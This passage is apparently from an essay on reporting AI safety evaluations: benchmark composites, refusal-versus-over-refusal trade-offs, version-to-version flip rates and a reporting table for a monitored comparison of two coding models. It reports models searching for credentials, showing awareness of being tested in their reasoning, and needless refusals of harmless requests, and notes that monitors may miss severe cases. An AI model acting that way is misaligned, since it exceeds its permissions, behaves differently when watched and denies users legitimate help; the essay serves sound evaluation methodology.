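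If benchmarks disagree, an evaluator needs to know which of them measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one underlying trait explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%.

They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two traits or three. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so knowing that a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting whether it repeats popular falsehoods. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to the trait it measures. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, grouped with the truthfulness test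 rather than the main refusal tests.

Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which counts refusals of harmless ones as failures (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a plain average hides this trade-off and counts refusal of harmful requests several times, because five of the eight benchmarks test it. Suppose a stricter model's failure rate is 10 points lower than another model's on each of those five benchmarks, 30 points higher on OR-Bench-Hard, and the same on the other two. Its average failure rate is 2.5 points lower, so it looks safer overall (author's calculation).

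### A small net gain can hide many changes

Even on one benchmark, a small improvement can be the net result of many gains and losses. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) examined this on a test of capability, not safety. Two pairs of small models answered 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

| | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse | Net gain in accuracy |
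|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 11.0% | 10.3% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 15.3% | 12.7% | 2.8 points |

Cacioli calls these changes reliable, which is too strong. Under the paper's rule, a question counts as changed if the number of correct answers out of ten moves by two or more. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed (author's calculation). Cacioli also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance alone would produce, and Qwen's count of worsened questions was within that range. For Llama, the paper gives two conflicting counts, about 206 and 270, and only the larger exceeds the chance limit of 229.

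The results by subject are more reliable because each subject has 500 questions. Llama 3.1 scored lower than its predecessor in physics, as did Qwen 3 in law, although both improved overall. Someone who chose Qwen 3 for legal work because of its higher average would have picked the version that scored lower in law.

In a safety test, the equivalent is a model that fixes old failures and introduces new ones. The OpenAI comparison doesn't show how much of this happened. If all 34 of Astra's severe flags were on tasks where Sol also got one, Astra removed 39 severe failures and added none. If none were, it removed 73 and added 34. The headline is "53% fewer" in both cases, but the difference matters because existing safeguards are least likely to catch new failures. OpenAI ran both models on the same tasks, so it could publish the number of tasks on which both got a severe flag.

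### When a single number is sound

There is still a good case for publishing a single number. Someone choosing one model must weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a published formula for combining the scores at least lets other people criticize the weights. Most readers won't study forty failure rates, and a company that publishes only those rates leaves journalists to choose which one to quote.

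Choosing the headline measure in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. If two equally safe models take 20 unrelated tests, the newer one has about a 40% chance of looking significantly better on at least one (author's calculation). Even Stewart and colleagues, who criticize composites, accept that a composite can rank overall safety and that such a ranking is enough for some purposes.

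A composite score is easiest to defend when changing the weights wouldn't change which model ranks higher. GPT-5 does at least as well as Grok-4 on all five HELM benchmarks, so no choice of weights puts Grok-4 ahead. The comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is almost as clear. Gemini is ahead by 0.01 on one benchmark and 0.02 on another, but GPT-5 is ahead by 0.33 on HarmBench, so Gemini could rank higher only if HarmBench had very little weight.

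When each model is ahead on some measures by larger margins, the weights determine which one scores as safer overall. The evaluator then has to justify the weights, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend, and should set them before seeing the scores. Some harms should stay out of the average and have their own limits. For example, fewer needless refusals shouldn't make up for a model giving usable help with a biological weapon.

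A single number for a single behavior is easier to justify if the counts are published with it. OpenAI could have written, "On 54,218 coding tasks, our monitor flagged severe misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol." That is about as long as the sentence OpenAI published, and readers can use it to calculate the ratio, the difference and a rough confidence interval.

### A reporting table for the OpenAI comparison

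A fuller report would put the following figures beside the headline number. The rates are OpenAI's, and the author calculated the intervals by treating the tasks as independent and unmatched.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above | 73 of 54,218 (0.135%) | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) | Ratio 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70); Astra lower by 0.072 points (0.035 to 0.109) |
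| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 | Each rate is below about 1 in 18,000, if the monitor recognizes such behavior |
| Severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | Astra lower by 5.8 points (5.4 to 6.3) |
| Severity 2 alone | Not reported | Not reported | Needed to check dominance |
| Severe flags on the same task | Not reported | Not reported | Needed to count new failures and to use the matching |
| Credential searching | Fewer flags | More flags | Astra worse |
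| Awareness of a test in the reasoning | 2.8% | 9.6% | About 57% fewer severe flags for Astra where neither model showed it |
| Share of severe cases the monitor catches | Unknown | Unknown | A lower share for Astra would make it look safer than it is |
| Setting | Final turns of coding conversations at OpenAI | Same | Says little about other users or longer sessions |

OpenAI could fill in the severity 2 row and the overlap from data it already has. Measuring the monitor's catch rate would require new work by human reviewers, but the catch rate matters most because it could change the conclusion, not just its precision.

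Based on the interval for the risk difference, moving tasks from Sol to Astra would avoid one severe flag per 915 to 2,900 tasks (author's calculation). For a company that runs a hundred tasks a day, that is one fewer severe flag every nine days to a month, assuming its tasks resemble OpenAI's.

### Which measure to lead with

The right headline measure depends on the question that readers need answered.

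| Question | Lead with | Publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does something serious go wrong? | Each model's rate at or above a severity level fixed in advance | Counts, the difference and the ratio |
| How many failures would switching models prevent? | Risk difference in the setting where people will use the model | Both rates |
| By what factor did a rare failure become rarer? | Risk ratio | Counts of failures and an interval |
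| Which model does less total harm? | Difference in average harm, with a stated weight for each level | Results under other reasonable weights |
| Which model answers the same request more safely? | Shares of prompts won, tied and lost | How large the wins and losses are |
| How far has a whole range of scores moved? | Hodges-Lehmann shift, if there are few ties | Differences at high quantiles |
| How bad are the worst cases? | Tail average | Rates at each severity level and a human review of the cases |
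| Is one model safer however people weigh severity? | First-order dominance | The share at or above every level |
| Which model holds up against a persistent attacker? | Failure rate at the attacker's number of attempts | Rates for one attempt and for several larger numbers |
| Is the new model no worse than the old one? | Confidence interval compared with a margin fixed in advance | The reason for the margin |
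| Where did the new model get worse? | Failure rates by category | Prompts that only the new model fails |

For pass-or-fail scores, several of these rows use the same two failure rates, and the evaluator only has to decide whether to subtract or divide them. For severity levels, the most useful addition to any headline number is the share of scores at or above each level, because readers can calculate most of the other unmatched measures from it. With matched prompts, publishing the scores for each prompt lets readers calculate the remaining measures.
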